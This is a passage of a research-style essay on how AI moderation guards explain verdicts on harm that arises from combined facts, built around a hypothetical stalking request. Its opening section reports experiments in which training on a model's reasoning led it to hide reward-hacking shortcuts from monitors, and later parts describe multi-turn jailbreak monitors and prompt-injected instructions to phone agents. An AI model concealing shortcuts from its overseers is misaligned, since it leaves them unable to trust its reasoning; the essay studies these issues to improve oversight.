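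Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, which would look like success to anyone who read only the reasoning. But features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

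If the 26 percent increase applies to the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have risen by about 35, from 11 to 46, while the number of mentioned ones would have fallen by only about 9, from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because the features of a solution are only signs of a shortcut.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading system, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so grading the reasoning is the likely cause.

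The experiment tested a model doing tasks rather than a guard giving verdicts, but guards trained on their reasons run a similar risk. Suppose reviewers notice that the faulty guard keeps mentioning "ex-wife", and they mark its reasons down whenever it does. They would then see better reasons whether the guard learned to ignore the word or kept reacting to it but wrote about stalking instead.

A penalty on the final output alone can have the same effect. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes training a small open model on text puzzles. In some experiments, the model lost reward each time a certain word appeared in its final output. Reasoning that avoids the word tends to lead to output that avoids it too, so training can reinforce that reasoning even though the penalty never applies to it directly.

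If a service trains its guard not to tell blocked users which unverifiable claim would have changed the verdict, the guard might also stop mentioning that claim in the reasoning that moderators and developers read. It would be safer to let the guard write its full reason and have a separate system remove the sensitive details before users see it.

#### Reasoning that the model doesn't need to write

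More capable models may have less need to write down their reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and fourteen co-authors at OpenAI studied two abilities that make written reasoning less informative. One is solving problems without written steps, and the other is controlling what the written steps contain. Better initial training and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning, though they call their measures of both abilities imperfect.

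A guard that can connect the ex-wife's wish with the question about ferry towns in one step can reach the right verdict without writing the connection down. It may still write a sentence about it, perhaps an accurate one, but changing or deleting that sentence would then have no effect on the verdict. A developer could therefore learn very little from the fact that the sentence came before the verdict.

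### Checking a reason against the request

Written reasons can be useful even if they aren't faithful, because other people can check them. An appeal court can check a judge's reasons against the evidence and the law without knowing what went through the judge's mind. A moderator can check a guard's reasons in the same way, by asking whether the man said that his ex-wife had asked friends not to tell him where she lives, whether the photo contains clues to her town, and whether an answer would help him find it. The moderator can check the first point by reading sentence A, and needs only common sense for the other two. If all three hold and the policy forbids such help, the refusal is justified even if the guard reacted to the wrong word.

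A written reason also helps the blocked user. If the riddle was real, he can see from a reason that mentions his ex-wife's wish for secrecy what the service misunderstood, and object to it. Highlighting "ex-wife" would probably just offend him.

This defence works only for reasons specific enough to be wrong, such as "he threatened her", which a moderator can reject by reading three sentences. The reason also needs to separate what the request states from what the guard infers. The request states that "she asked their friends not to tell him", but the guard infers that "he wants to harm her", and a fluent paragraph can easily make the two seem equally certain.

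Checking the reason against the text isn't enough for developers, because the faulty guard's reason passes every such check without showing that the guard will also refuse the riddle.

A true reason can also hide unequal treatment from an auditor. Suppose a guard refuses the man's request but answers the same question from a woman looking for her ex-husband. Its reason for refusing the man would be correct and would justify the verdict. But the reason wouldn't mention the man's sex, so the auditor would discover the problem only by submitting both requests.

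## Can a structured graph of intent represent the whole verdict?

An intent graph gives each person, fact and purpose its own node and joins the nodes with labelled links. A fixed rule about the links can then produce the verdict. Unlike a written reason, the graph has a fixed way to separate what the man said from what the guard inferred about him.

The graph below has five kinds of node: the actor, who makes the request; the target, whom it affects; the facts given in the request; the help the actor asks for; and the actor's likely aim. Its four kinds of link show which person a node concerns, which other nodes it enables, which it conflicts with, and which message it comes from ("stated in").

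The term "intent graph" also refers to graphs that are not tools for judging harm. In *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), it is a map of the goals a user might switch between. *CID-GraphRAG* (2025) uses one to steer dialogues along paths that have worked before.

### The water tower request as a graph

The man is the actor and his ex-wife is the target. Sentence A states her wish, B gives the clues from her photo, and C is the request for a list of towns. His likely aim is to find out where she lives.

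| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Her wish that friends not tell him | concerns | the ex-wife and the man |
| The clues in her photo | concern | the ex-wife |
| The clues in her photo | enable | the list of towns |
| The list of towns | enables | finding out where she lives |
| Finding out where she lives | conflicts with | her wish |
| Her wish, the clues and the question | stated in | message 1 |

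The aim has no "stated in" link because the man never states it, so a moderator can see at once that the guard inferred it.

One possible rule is to classify a request as harmful if "enables" links lead from the stated facts, through the requested help, to an aim that conflicts with the target's wish. Deleting any of the three sentences breaks this chain, so the rule gives the right verdict on every version of the request. Unlike a single score for the group {A, B, C}, the graph also shows what each sentence contributes.

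In the three-message version, only the "stated in" links change. If we count only the man's messages, the wish links to message 1, the clues to message 2 and the question to message 3. The conflict appears at message 3, before the monitoring benchmark's harm window would open, but it links back to message 1, so a moderator looking for where the harm arose can see both messages. If the man had written A in another chat on Monday, the link would lead to that chat instead.

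In the harmless counterpart, the ex-wife wants him to guess the town. Finding out where she lives no longer conflicts with her wish, so the "conflicts with" link disappears. The "enables" links all stay, because the answer would still reveal her town.

### A precedent in secrecy rules

American rules on state secrets already treat some combinations this way. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship". That relationship must meet the usual standards for classification, and the separate items must not already reveal it. The conflict between the man's aim and his ex-wife's wish is an additional relationship of this kind.

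The order also requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified, much as a span explanation marks words. In a compilation, every portion might be marked "unclassified" while the document as a whole is secret, so the marks wouldn't show why it is secret. The order requires a concise written reason too, but an official could meet that requirement by citing only a category, such as military plans, without naming the relationship that made the document secret.

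Secrecy decisions are easier in one respect, because they depend on the damage that disclosure could do, and officials needn't guess what a particular reader wants. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify something, officials leave it unclassified. A moderation service could adopt a similar safeguard and refuse to act on a doubtful link.

### Forms with slots

Working guards mostly record less than this, and many of their structures are forms or trees. *PL-Guard* (2026) uses a form, which is a fixed list of statements about a request, such as that it asks how to build a weapon or poison someone, and combines them with probabilistic logic. A statement that the request seeks practical help with causing harm might cover the water tower request, but the guard would then have to combine A, B and C within that one statement, and the logic couldn't show how it did so.

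*Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (Calabrese, Ross and Lapata, 2022) presents a more detailed form for hate speech. Its dataset, PLEAD, contains 3,535 posts in which crowd workers marked the words that fill slots such as the target, a protected characteristic, a threat or a dehumanising comparison. A post breaks a policy rule only if it fills every slot the rule lists and the writer doesn't reject the hateful view. "Immigrants are parasites" breaks the rule on dehumanisation, but "Artists are parasites" doesn't, because a profession isn't a protected characteristic.

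This handles combinations better than REMEDy's labels for actions and targets, since the verdict depends on several slots at once. A policy on stalking could have slots for a person, a wish to stay hidden, clues to a place and a question about places. The water tower request would fill all four, but so would this harmless one:

> "My ex-wife asked our friends not to tell me where she lives. My brother sent me a photo of his new town as a riddle. It shows a blue water tower and a ferry. Which towns have both?"

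The form cannot record that the wish and the clues concern different people. In a graph, the clues would link to the brother, and finding his town would not conflict with anyone's wish.

The system trained on PLEAD made a similar mistake. In posts with several targets, it repeatedly attached the hateful expression to the wrong one. Calabrese and colleagues suggest nesting each opinion under its target and adding a slot for the person who holds the opinion. Both changes would make the form more like a graph.

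The system fills the slots first and then applies the policy's rules to them. Its verdicts reached an F1 of 74.8. Ordinary classifiers without slots did better, at 79 to 81, but classifiers with similar scores could differ greatly in what they had learned. Two that differed only in the random starting point of their training both had an F1 of 80.7, yet on HateCheck's positive sentences about protected groups, one was right 63 percent of the time and the other 23 percent.

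### Familiar expressions in new combinations

A form works only if the system recognises each slot regardless of what surrounds it. Otherwise the rules combine the wrong material. Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* with U-PLEAD, a set of about 364,000 synthetic posts. They combined targets and expressions from PLEAD so that each expression appears equally often with every target and in every class of post. Many of the combinations are deliberately implausible, because in real posts certain insults go with certain groups, and a model can learn the pairing instead of the insult.

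The researchers trained Google's Gemma 2 to find threats, using either PLEAD or a sample of U-PLEAD of about the same size. The F1 scores were:

| Trained on | Tested on PLEAD | Tested on U-PLEAD |
|---|---|---|
| PLEAD | 73.8 | 56.6 |
| U-PLEAD | 73.0 | 76.1 |

Every threat in the U-PLEAD test was also in the training data from PLEAD, yet the model trained on that data often missed them in new contexts. It detected "should be shot" in a direct insult but missed the same words when the writer was reporting other people's beliefs. The odd style of synthetic posts may explain some of these misses, although the model trained on synthetic posts performed well on real ones.

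The researchers then replaced three quarters of the training posts for the full task with posts from U-PLEAD. They tested the models on eight kinds of new combination, some with groups or expressions that U-PLEAD doesn't contain. For Gemma, the F1 for slots rose from 23.0 to 45.0, the share of posts whose whole structure was correct rose from 0.5 to 5.9 percent, and the verdict score rose from 46.9 to 50.3. An expert who checked a sample found that only about 76 percent of the test labels were right, so even a perfect system would score well below 100. On the original PLEAD posts, the verdict score fell by less than 2 points.

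Balanced training improved the explanations a lot and the verdicts slightly. It also caused a new kind of false alarm. In two of the eight tests, every post is harmless, typically because the writer rejects the hateful view. The retrained models recognised more slots in these posts and so triggered more of the policy's rules. Presumably they found the hateful expression but missed the unfamiliar wording that rejected it. A guard that found the photo and the question about towns but overlooked the word "riddle" would make the same mistake.

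### A tree of consequences

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYANALYST*, have a guard consider what would happen if an assistant answered the request. A language model lists the people and groups that the answer might affect, then the actions that could harm or benefit each of them, then the effects of each action. Every effect gets a likelihood, a severity and a label for whether it is immediate. A separate formula adds up all the effects:

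H = Σ γ · W(action) · W(likelihood) · W(severity) · W(immediacy)

H is the harmfulness score, and the W terms are weights. Benefits count as negative, and γ reduces their influence and that of later effects. For the water tower request, the tree might have one branch in which the ex-wife loses her privacy, with a high likelihood, and another in which the man gains information. For the riddle, the likelihood of harm to her should be low, and low-likelihood effects have weights close to zero.

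The formula has 28 adjustable numbers, which Li and colleagues set using 500 labelled requests. A service worried about stalking could raise the weight for privacy without retraining the language model. The fitted numbers also show how the formula weighs benefits against harms, a value judgement that is hidden in most guards. A benefit counts for 7.6 percent as much as a comparable harm, so about 13 benefits balance one harm of the same size.

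To build the trees with less compute, the researchers trained two small models on 18.5 million entries that larger models had written for about 19,000 requests. The resulting guard averaged an F1 of 81.2, against 71.7 for WildGuard, the best of the existing guards, and 81.6 for GPT-4. But 88 percent of the test requests come from two collections made up of unsafe requests, where a guard that flags more will score better. On WildGuardTest, which also includes harmless requests, WildGuard was slightly ahead on plain requests (91.7 against 90.9) and further ahead on adversarial ones (85.5 against 79.6). The trees also took 6.12 seconds per request, compared with 0.22 for WildGuard. Running the two small models in parallel would halve the trees' time.

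Those 18.5 million entries average nearly a thousand per request, far too many for a moderator with a queue. The larger problem for combined harm is that a tree has no links between its branches. Each effect belongs to one action, and each action to one person or group. The tree can record that the ex-wife may lose her privacy, but not that this conflicts with what she asked of her friends. It also doesn't link its entries to sentences in the request.

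The score is a sum, so deleting an entry changes it by exactly that entry's share, and the entries' separate scores fully describe the weighing. But the model combined A, B and C before the weighing, when it judged that harm to the ex-wife was likely, and the tree contains only the result of that judgement.

### Records that grow with the conversation

A few monitors do build graphs and extend them with each message. *An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multi-turn jailbreak on LLMs* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents one called G-Guard. It extracts the people, things and relationships in each message, adds a node for the message itself, and merges everything with the graph from earlier messages. It then looks up the most similar question in a labelled collection and adds that question, marked harmful or benign, as another node. A neural network then classifies the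 newest message by passing information along the graph's links.

In conversations built from the JailbreakBench collection, G-Guard was right 76 percent of the time with the nearest labelled question and 53 percent without it. Flagging nothing would have scored 50 percent. The graph seems to have helped more on conversations that ChatGPT generated, where accuracy without the labelled question was 80 percent and flagging everything would have scored about 65 percent. The gain from the labelled questions is suspect because some of them come from the same collections as the tests, so the nearest match may sometimes be the question from which a test conversation was made.

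G-Guard's graph has a more basic weakness as an explanation, because the network turns it into numbers before classifying the message. A moderator could see that "ex-wife", "photo" and "ferry" were connected but not which connection mattered. G-Guard also drops less relevant nodes when the graph grows too large. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may lose important context when harm is spread over many messages.

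Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, calculate a score directly from a graph. Their monitor records what the assistant has revealed about each person, organisation or place. Its score is

Σ w · a² / Σ w_max

where w is the total sensitivity of what the assistant has revealed about one of these, a is the share of its listed attributes revealed so far, and w_max is the highest possible w. Squaring a makes a nearly complete profile count for much more than scattered facts.

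This suits a case where someone assembles a profile piece by piece, but not the water tower request. The paper's example list for a person has six attributes, including name, employer and location, so if the assistant revealed only the ex-wife's location, a² would be 1/36. Even with the highest sensitivity for location and the lowest for everything else, her score would stay below 2 percent of the maximum. Her wish would not enter the graph, because the man mentions it and the monitor extracts facts from the assistant's replies. The graph also has links between people and things, but the formula doesn't use them.

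The monitor adds this score to two others, one for a drifting topic and one for a falling rate of refusals. In a test on conversations that gradually collect personal facts, the combined score had an AUC of 0.16, so it usually ranked harmless conversations above harmful ones. Without the topic score, the AUC was 0.68. GPT-4o-mini reached 1.00 by reading the transcripts. The harmless conversations were about historical figures such as Marie Curie, whose stories contain many names and places, so the graph contained more about them than about the invented targets of the harmful conversations. A small network trained on the same signals also reached 1.00, but the network makes that decision, and the graph is only one of its inputs.

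Mishra and colleagues propose giving reviewers a structured certificate that lists the scores behind each intervention. In this test, such a certificate would often have accurately recorded the scores that led to a bad decision.

*MobileGrail* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents that operate phone apps, which keeps a written record from step to step. One field lists what the user has authorised, and another lists instructions the agent has come across that the user didn't authorise, along with any conflicts. If the user asked only for a comparison and an email contains an instruction to revoke an invitation, that instruction goes in the second field. The record is a form, but it includes something very close to a "conflicts with" link. It would need another field for the water tower request, because the man authorises everything himself and the missing consent is his ex-wife's.

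Other systems use the terms "graph" or "intent" but don't record a request this way. *KG-DF* (2025) extracts a prompt's main intentions, but its graph stores general safety knowledge.

### Errors in the nodes

If a fixed rule calculates the verdict from the graph, the graph faithfully explains that last step, because nothing else can affect the verdict. This is why Calabrese and colleagues chose to fill PLEAD's slots before applying the rules. If a guard reaches a verdict first and then draws a graph to match, the graph may not show how the guard decided, just as a written explanation may not.

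Even when the steps are in the right order, the guarantee doesn't cover how the guard produced the nodes. The faulty guard that reacts to "ex-wife" could draw a correct graph of the water tower request and still add a false conflict to the graph of the riddle.

Training can also fit the nodes to the verdict without making them a much better explanation of it. One version of the PLEAD system received an extra penalty during training when its slots led to the wrong rule. This raised the F1 of its verdicts from 69.5 to 74.8, but the F1 of its filled-in structures rose only from 51.9 to 53.0, and on harmless posts the structures' F1 fell from 38.5 to 36.2.

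Some nodes are invented. In a post about sexually active couples, the PLEAD system named "women" as the target, an error the researchers attribute to stereotypes in the data. The water tower graph has six nodes and six links, not counting the "stated in" links. If a guard got each of these right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole graph right only 54 percent of the time. Many errors would leave the verdict unchanged, but verdicts on combined harm are unusually sensitive to errors because every step of the chain is necessary. A guard that overlooked the word "not" in sentence A would miss the conflict and pass the request.

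### Harms that don't fit, and aims nobody stated

The set of nodes and links also limits which harms a graph can represent. The set above works for requests that go against somebody's wishes. It can't represent the meme with the skunk and the compliment about smell, because that meme contains no request for help and its harm lies in a comparison. Designers can add a "compares" link, but only after someone notices the need for it. They could instead let a language model generate its own labels, as *SAFETYANALYST* does for the people affected. That covers more cases, but a fixed rule can't use a label that its designers didn't anticipate.

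The node that states the user's likely aim is the one most likely to be unfair to the user. The man's question supports the modest inference that he wants to know where his ex-wife lives. Saying that he wants to hurt her would be a serious accusation, and a diagram would show it in the same kind of box as a sentence he actually wrote. If the service keeps the graph, the accusation may also influence how it treats his later requests.

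One remedy is to replace the aim with the likely effect of answering. Whether the man is dangerous, curious or lonely, the list of towns could reveal where the ex-wife lives, which conflicts with her wish. The rule still works, and the service can explain its refusal without accusing him. *SAFETYANALYST* shows that a guard can reach verdicts from likely effects alone. But some requests are hard to judge without considering the purpose, such as a question that either a locksmith or a burglar might ask.

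The service can also ask the user what they intend before deciding whether to refuse. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a monitor that can have the assistant do this. The monitor infers the user's intent from the conversation and advises the assistant in ordinary text, without a graph. *Useless but Safe?* tests whether a model that was right to be cautious becomes useful once the user explains, or ignores the explanation. It uses 5,970 simulated conversations in which a request looks harmful but the user means no harm.

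If the man replied that the photo was a riddle, his answer would become a new node with its own "stated in" link, and the conflict would disappear. A moderator could then see that the new verdict depends entirely on his word.

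## How can we test whether an explanation of combined harm is any good?

Highlights, edits, written reasons and intent graphs look very different, but a reader should learn something from each about how the guard behaves. We can therefore test them all the same way, by comparing what readers expect the guard to do after seeing an explanation with what it does. This requires running the guard, which a developer or auditor can do but a blocked user usually can't.

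### Four tests on one request

The first step is to run the guard on all eight versions of the water tower request: each sentence alone, each pair, all three and none. A correct guard flags only the full request. The faulty guard that reacts to "ex-wife" also flags sentence A alone, so an explanation that attributes the flag to the combination is false for that guard. The next test uses these eight verdicts as the correct answers.

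The next test is whether the explanation shows which parts the verdict needs. A reader who sees only the explanation predicts what the verdict would be if the man left out A, or both A and B. The reader then does the same with the explanation for a message that contains three separate threats, any one of which is enough to make it harmful. The right answers are "harmless" for the water tower request and "still harmful" for the threats. Asking about two parts at once matters because "any two suffice" and "any one suffices" give the same verdict when only one part is missing. Three Shapley scores of 1/3 fail this test because they are the same for both messages.

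A harder test changes the parts of the request instead of removing them. Readers get the explanation but not the original request, and they predict the guard's verdict on new versions of it. Most versions should be harmless counterparts such as the riddle, but a few should be harmful requests in different words, so that readers can't score well by always answering "harmless". A second group makes the same predictions without the explanation, and the difference in accuracy between the groups shows how much the explanation helped.

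*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls this property counterfactual simulatability and measures two aspects of it. Generality is how widely an explanation applies to unseen cases, and precision is how well the reader's predictions match the model's behaviour. Readers can also say they can't tell. The explanation "This request raised safety concerns" would leave them unable to tell in almost every case, so it has very little generality.

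For a conversation, the explanation should also lead the reader to the right messages. The tester can find these by removing each of the man's messages in turn, generating new replies where necessary, and running the monitor again. If he mentioned his ex-wife's wish twice, removing either message alone might not change the monitor's result, so the tester should also remove messages in groups.

Suppose he also asked for a dinner recipe between B and C. The messages that matter are still A, B and C. An explanation that names only C, because the monitor's score crossed the threshold there, misses the other two. An explanation that quotes everything includes all three but also the recipe, and in a chat of forty messages the important ones would be hard to pick out. The test therefore needs two scores: the share of the important messages that the explanation names, and the share of the named messages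 that are important. Neither score measures whether the flag came inside the harm window.

### A convincing explanation that fails

A hypothetical guard flags any message containing all three of the words "ex-wife", "photo" and "towns". It flags the full water tower request and none of its parts, so its eight verdicts match a correct guard's. Its written reason is that the man wants to use his ex-wife's photo to work out where she lives, although she has asked their friends not to tell him.

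Twenty readers rate this reason 4.6 out of 5 for how convincing it is. Another twenty see only a list of the three words, which they rate 1.9, and a third group of twenty sees no explanation. All sixty readers then predict the guard's verdict on five new messages.

| New message | Guard's verdict | Correct with no explanation | Correct with written reason | Correct with word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
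| The riddle | Harmful | 6 | 1 | 19 |
| She asked their friends to tell him | Harmful | 7 | 2 | 19 |
| He posted the photo himself | Harmful | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| "Which paintings have both?" | Harmless | 15 | 18 | 19 |
| Original request, with "former wife" | Harmless | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| Total out of 100 | | 38 | 23 | 90 |

Readers with the written reason predicted the guard's verdicts less accurately than readers with no explanation. They expected the verdict to depend on what the ex-wife wants, but for this guard it doesn't. Readers with the word list could predict nearly every verdict, even though the list looks silly.

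If a correct guard had given the same written reason, the same predictions would have scored 93 out of 100, compared with 72 for readers without an explanation. The convincingness rating would still have been 4.6, because the readers who gave it saw only the text. The reason and the word list also look almost equally good on the question about paintings, so a test made up of such messages would not have revealed the problem.

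### What prediction tests have found

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a prediction test with 28 people, though not on moderation. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question, then predicted its answer to a changed version of the question, with and without its explanation. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance with 700 test questions.

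The participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped them when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. If the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover, they had no basis for a prediction. Harmless counterparts change conditions in this way, so an explanation that leaves out the ex-wife's wish can't help anyone predict the model's answer to the riddle. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's answer.

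Using language models as the readers would be much cheaper, but a model's score is poor evidence of what a moderator would learn. The models that took this test gained 15 to 32 percentage points from explanations on average, far more than people did. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, while coin flips would match half the time.

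That limits what we can conclude from *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), which compares explanation formats with GPT-5-mini as the reader. GPT-5-mini predicted how three small models would answer questions about a passage, and Hong and Roth measured how much each kind of explanation improved its predictions.

| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |
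| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reason written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Single words were useless without the words around them. Having another model rewrite the highlighted evidence as a fluent sentence added only about 2 points.

Step-by-step reasoning did best. Reasoning by Meta's Llama improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2, so the reader had apparently learned a lot about the passage and only a little about Llama. A written reason about the water tower request could likewise show readers what makes the request harmful without telling them anything about the guard.

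### Do explanations help people moderate?

Moderators need to decide cases quickly and correctly, but they rarely need to predict a guard's next verdict. Even an unfaithful explanation might help them decide. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, studied this with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts from the hate speech collection PLEAD. A third of the posts had no explanation, a third had a generic description of the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third had structured explanations, which marked the relevant words and labelled them as, for example, a target or a dehumanising comparison.

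The researchers used PLEAD's human markings instead of a system's output, but deliberately added errors. In each setting, a tenth of the posts broke no rule, and another tenth broke a rule but had a wrong explanation.

Structured explanations saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 percent of their time, while generic ones made no difference. Nine moderators became significantly faster with structured explanations and three became slower. Those three had all started the experiment with structured explanations. Accuracy didn't change significantly with either kind, even on the posts with wrong explanations. Afterwards, 84 percent said they preferred the structured kind, and most said they looked at the generic ones only when in doubt.

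This is good evidence that specific explanations save experienced moderators some time, but not that they prevent mistakes. The explanations were also much better than a machine could supply, since the best system for PLEAD got only about half of the structure right. Some moderators also said they still had to read the whole post to understand the marked words in context, which they would always have to do with combined harm.

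Studies of less experienced people give more reason to worry about trust. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether these were right or wrong, and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people science and mathematics problems that were meant to be too hard for them to check. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and the paper's figures imply these results:

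| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The table supports a milder conclusion, because these explanations raised acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones. Explanations that argued both for and against an answer were the only kind that noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong answers, but with groups this small, a 6-point difference could be chance.

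A larger study found a stronger effect. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, had 450 people report illegal posts on a mock social network and choose the law that each post broke. Of these, 300 had help from an AI assistant, which was set up to be right about one post and wrong about another. When it was wrong, 46 percent of people chose the correct law if they saw a single suggestion with a reason, compared with 74 percent if they saw arguments for and against several laws. When it was right, the figures were 87 and 82 percent. Weighing the arguments took about half a minute longer.

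Only the first of the two displays highlighted one law in advance, so some of the improvement may come from making people choose for themselves. Still, the idea is easy to try with moderators. For the water tower request, the display could add that the man never states a purpose and that people often ask such questions as a game.

### Reasons under the Digital Services Act

Users in the European Union have a legal right to some of this information. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a statement of reasons when removing or restricting those users' content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The statement must cover the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the rule applied, why the content falls under that rule, and how to seek redress. It is less clear whether the duty applies when a chatbot service declines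 to answer the man's question, because the service has not obviously removed or restricted any of his content.

The law requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) that the law sets no benchmark for precision, so platforms decide how precise to be.

Platforms must also send their statements to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion in November 2026. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) examined 439 million statements from eight large platforms and found that automated systems had enforced the vast majority of decisions. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, 2024) analysed 131 million statements and concluded that compliance was still a problem, partly because the database leaves platforms so much discretion. Ranucci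 and colleagues report that over 99.8 percent of the statements in that analysis cited the platform's own terms instead of a law.

A platform can cite its terms and still give a specific reason, but few seem to do so. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined one statement from each of 25 platforms. Eighteen statements had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, and on a stricter reading 24 had none. The one statement that passed both readings concerned a browser extension that requested two named permissions it didn't use. Another platform filled the required facts field with "VIDE", French for "empty".

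The sample is small, and a language model coded it before Brandes checked it. It contains only public entries, and the statements that users received may have included more. The public entries leave out the moderated content and the redress information, which concerns only the user. Without the content, an outsider can't check whether a reason is true, let alone whether the harm came from a combination.

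### How much should each reader see?

The Act already gives different readers different amounts of information. Users receive the full statement, the public sees a version without personal data, and researchers can apply for access to the underlying content. For dangerous requests, a service may want to give auditors more information than it gives users, because the user may be the person it needs to guard against.

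For the water tower request, a sensible division might be:

| Reader | What the service shows |
|---|---|
| The man | The rule, the fact from his message that the refusal relied on, and how to object |
| Moderator | All three sentences and their roles, what the guard inferred, and reasons to allow the request |
| Auditor | The moderator's version, the verdicts on altered requests, and a way to run new ones |
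| Developer | The auditor's version, plus attributions and other technical records |

The difficult entry is the fact shown to the man, because it could help him object if he is honest or rewrite his request if he isn't. In most privacy cases, quoting his sentence about her wish seems worth the risk, since he wrote it himself and the refusal already gives him a strong hint. For subjects where one successful attempt could hurt many people, the service could name only the rule. Either way, it should also tell him that the refusal isn't a finding that he meant harm.

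None of the human studies above measured how much a detailed explanation helps a malicious user, so this division is based on judgement. A service could measure the risk by giving testers either short or full explanations and comparing how often each group then obtains forbidden help.

A short explanation must still be true. On the prediction test, the man's version can be less general than the auditor's, so he often can't tell what the guard would do. But it should be just as precise, meaning that the predictions he does make should be right as often as the auditor's. If users confidently predict the wrong verdicts after reading the short version, the service has misled them.

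Moderators may also want explanations with several levels of detail, so that they can stop reading once a case is clear. *MoMoE* (2025) describes a moderation system of several expert models that gives a one-line summary, then key points, then a record of how each model voted. The researchers checked 120 of these explanations, and all of them matched the votes. But the votes don't show why any model voted as it did, so an explanation could match them and still fail the prediction test.

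More detailed explanations aren't always welcome. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025) reports interviews about filters that hide hateful comments about disabled people. Some participants trusted a specific label more than a general warning and felt less need to look at the hidden comment, but others found the specific label itself upsetting.

An auditor shouldn't rely on the service's own account. Brandes constructed a decision record that falsely presented a divided vote as unanimous, and it passed all four of the paper's automated checks. Comparing it with someone else's log of the vote would have exposed the falsehood. The equivalent test for a guard is to run it on new messages that the service didn't choose.

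### What existing benchmarks leave out

Existing benchmarks include some of this procedure. HateXplain's deletion and keep-only tests can together distinguish a part that is necessary from one that is sufficient, but LEG used only the deletion test. REMEDy had readers rate the marks, but the invented guard's written reason would also get good ratings.

Other datasets contain useful examples but test only whether a model judges harm correctly, not how well it explains the harm. VLSU's separate ratings can show that each part is harmless alone, and XSTest and HateCheck include harmless counterparts to harmful examples. The monitoring benchmark by Pramod and colleagues scores when a monitor flags a conversation, but not whether it identifies the earlier messages that made the flag necessary.

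None of these benchmarks tests whether readers can predict a guard's verdicts from its explanations. Running the guard on altered requests takes little compute, and much of the material already exists, so the main expense would be paying readers. A study would need about 350 predictions in each group to reliably detect an improvement in accuracy from 60 to 70 percent, and more if each reader made several predictions.
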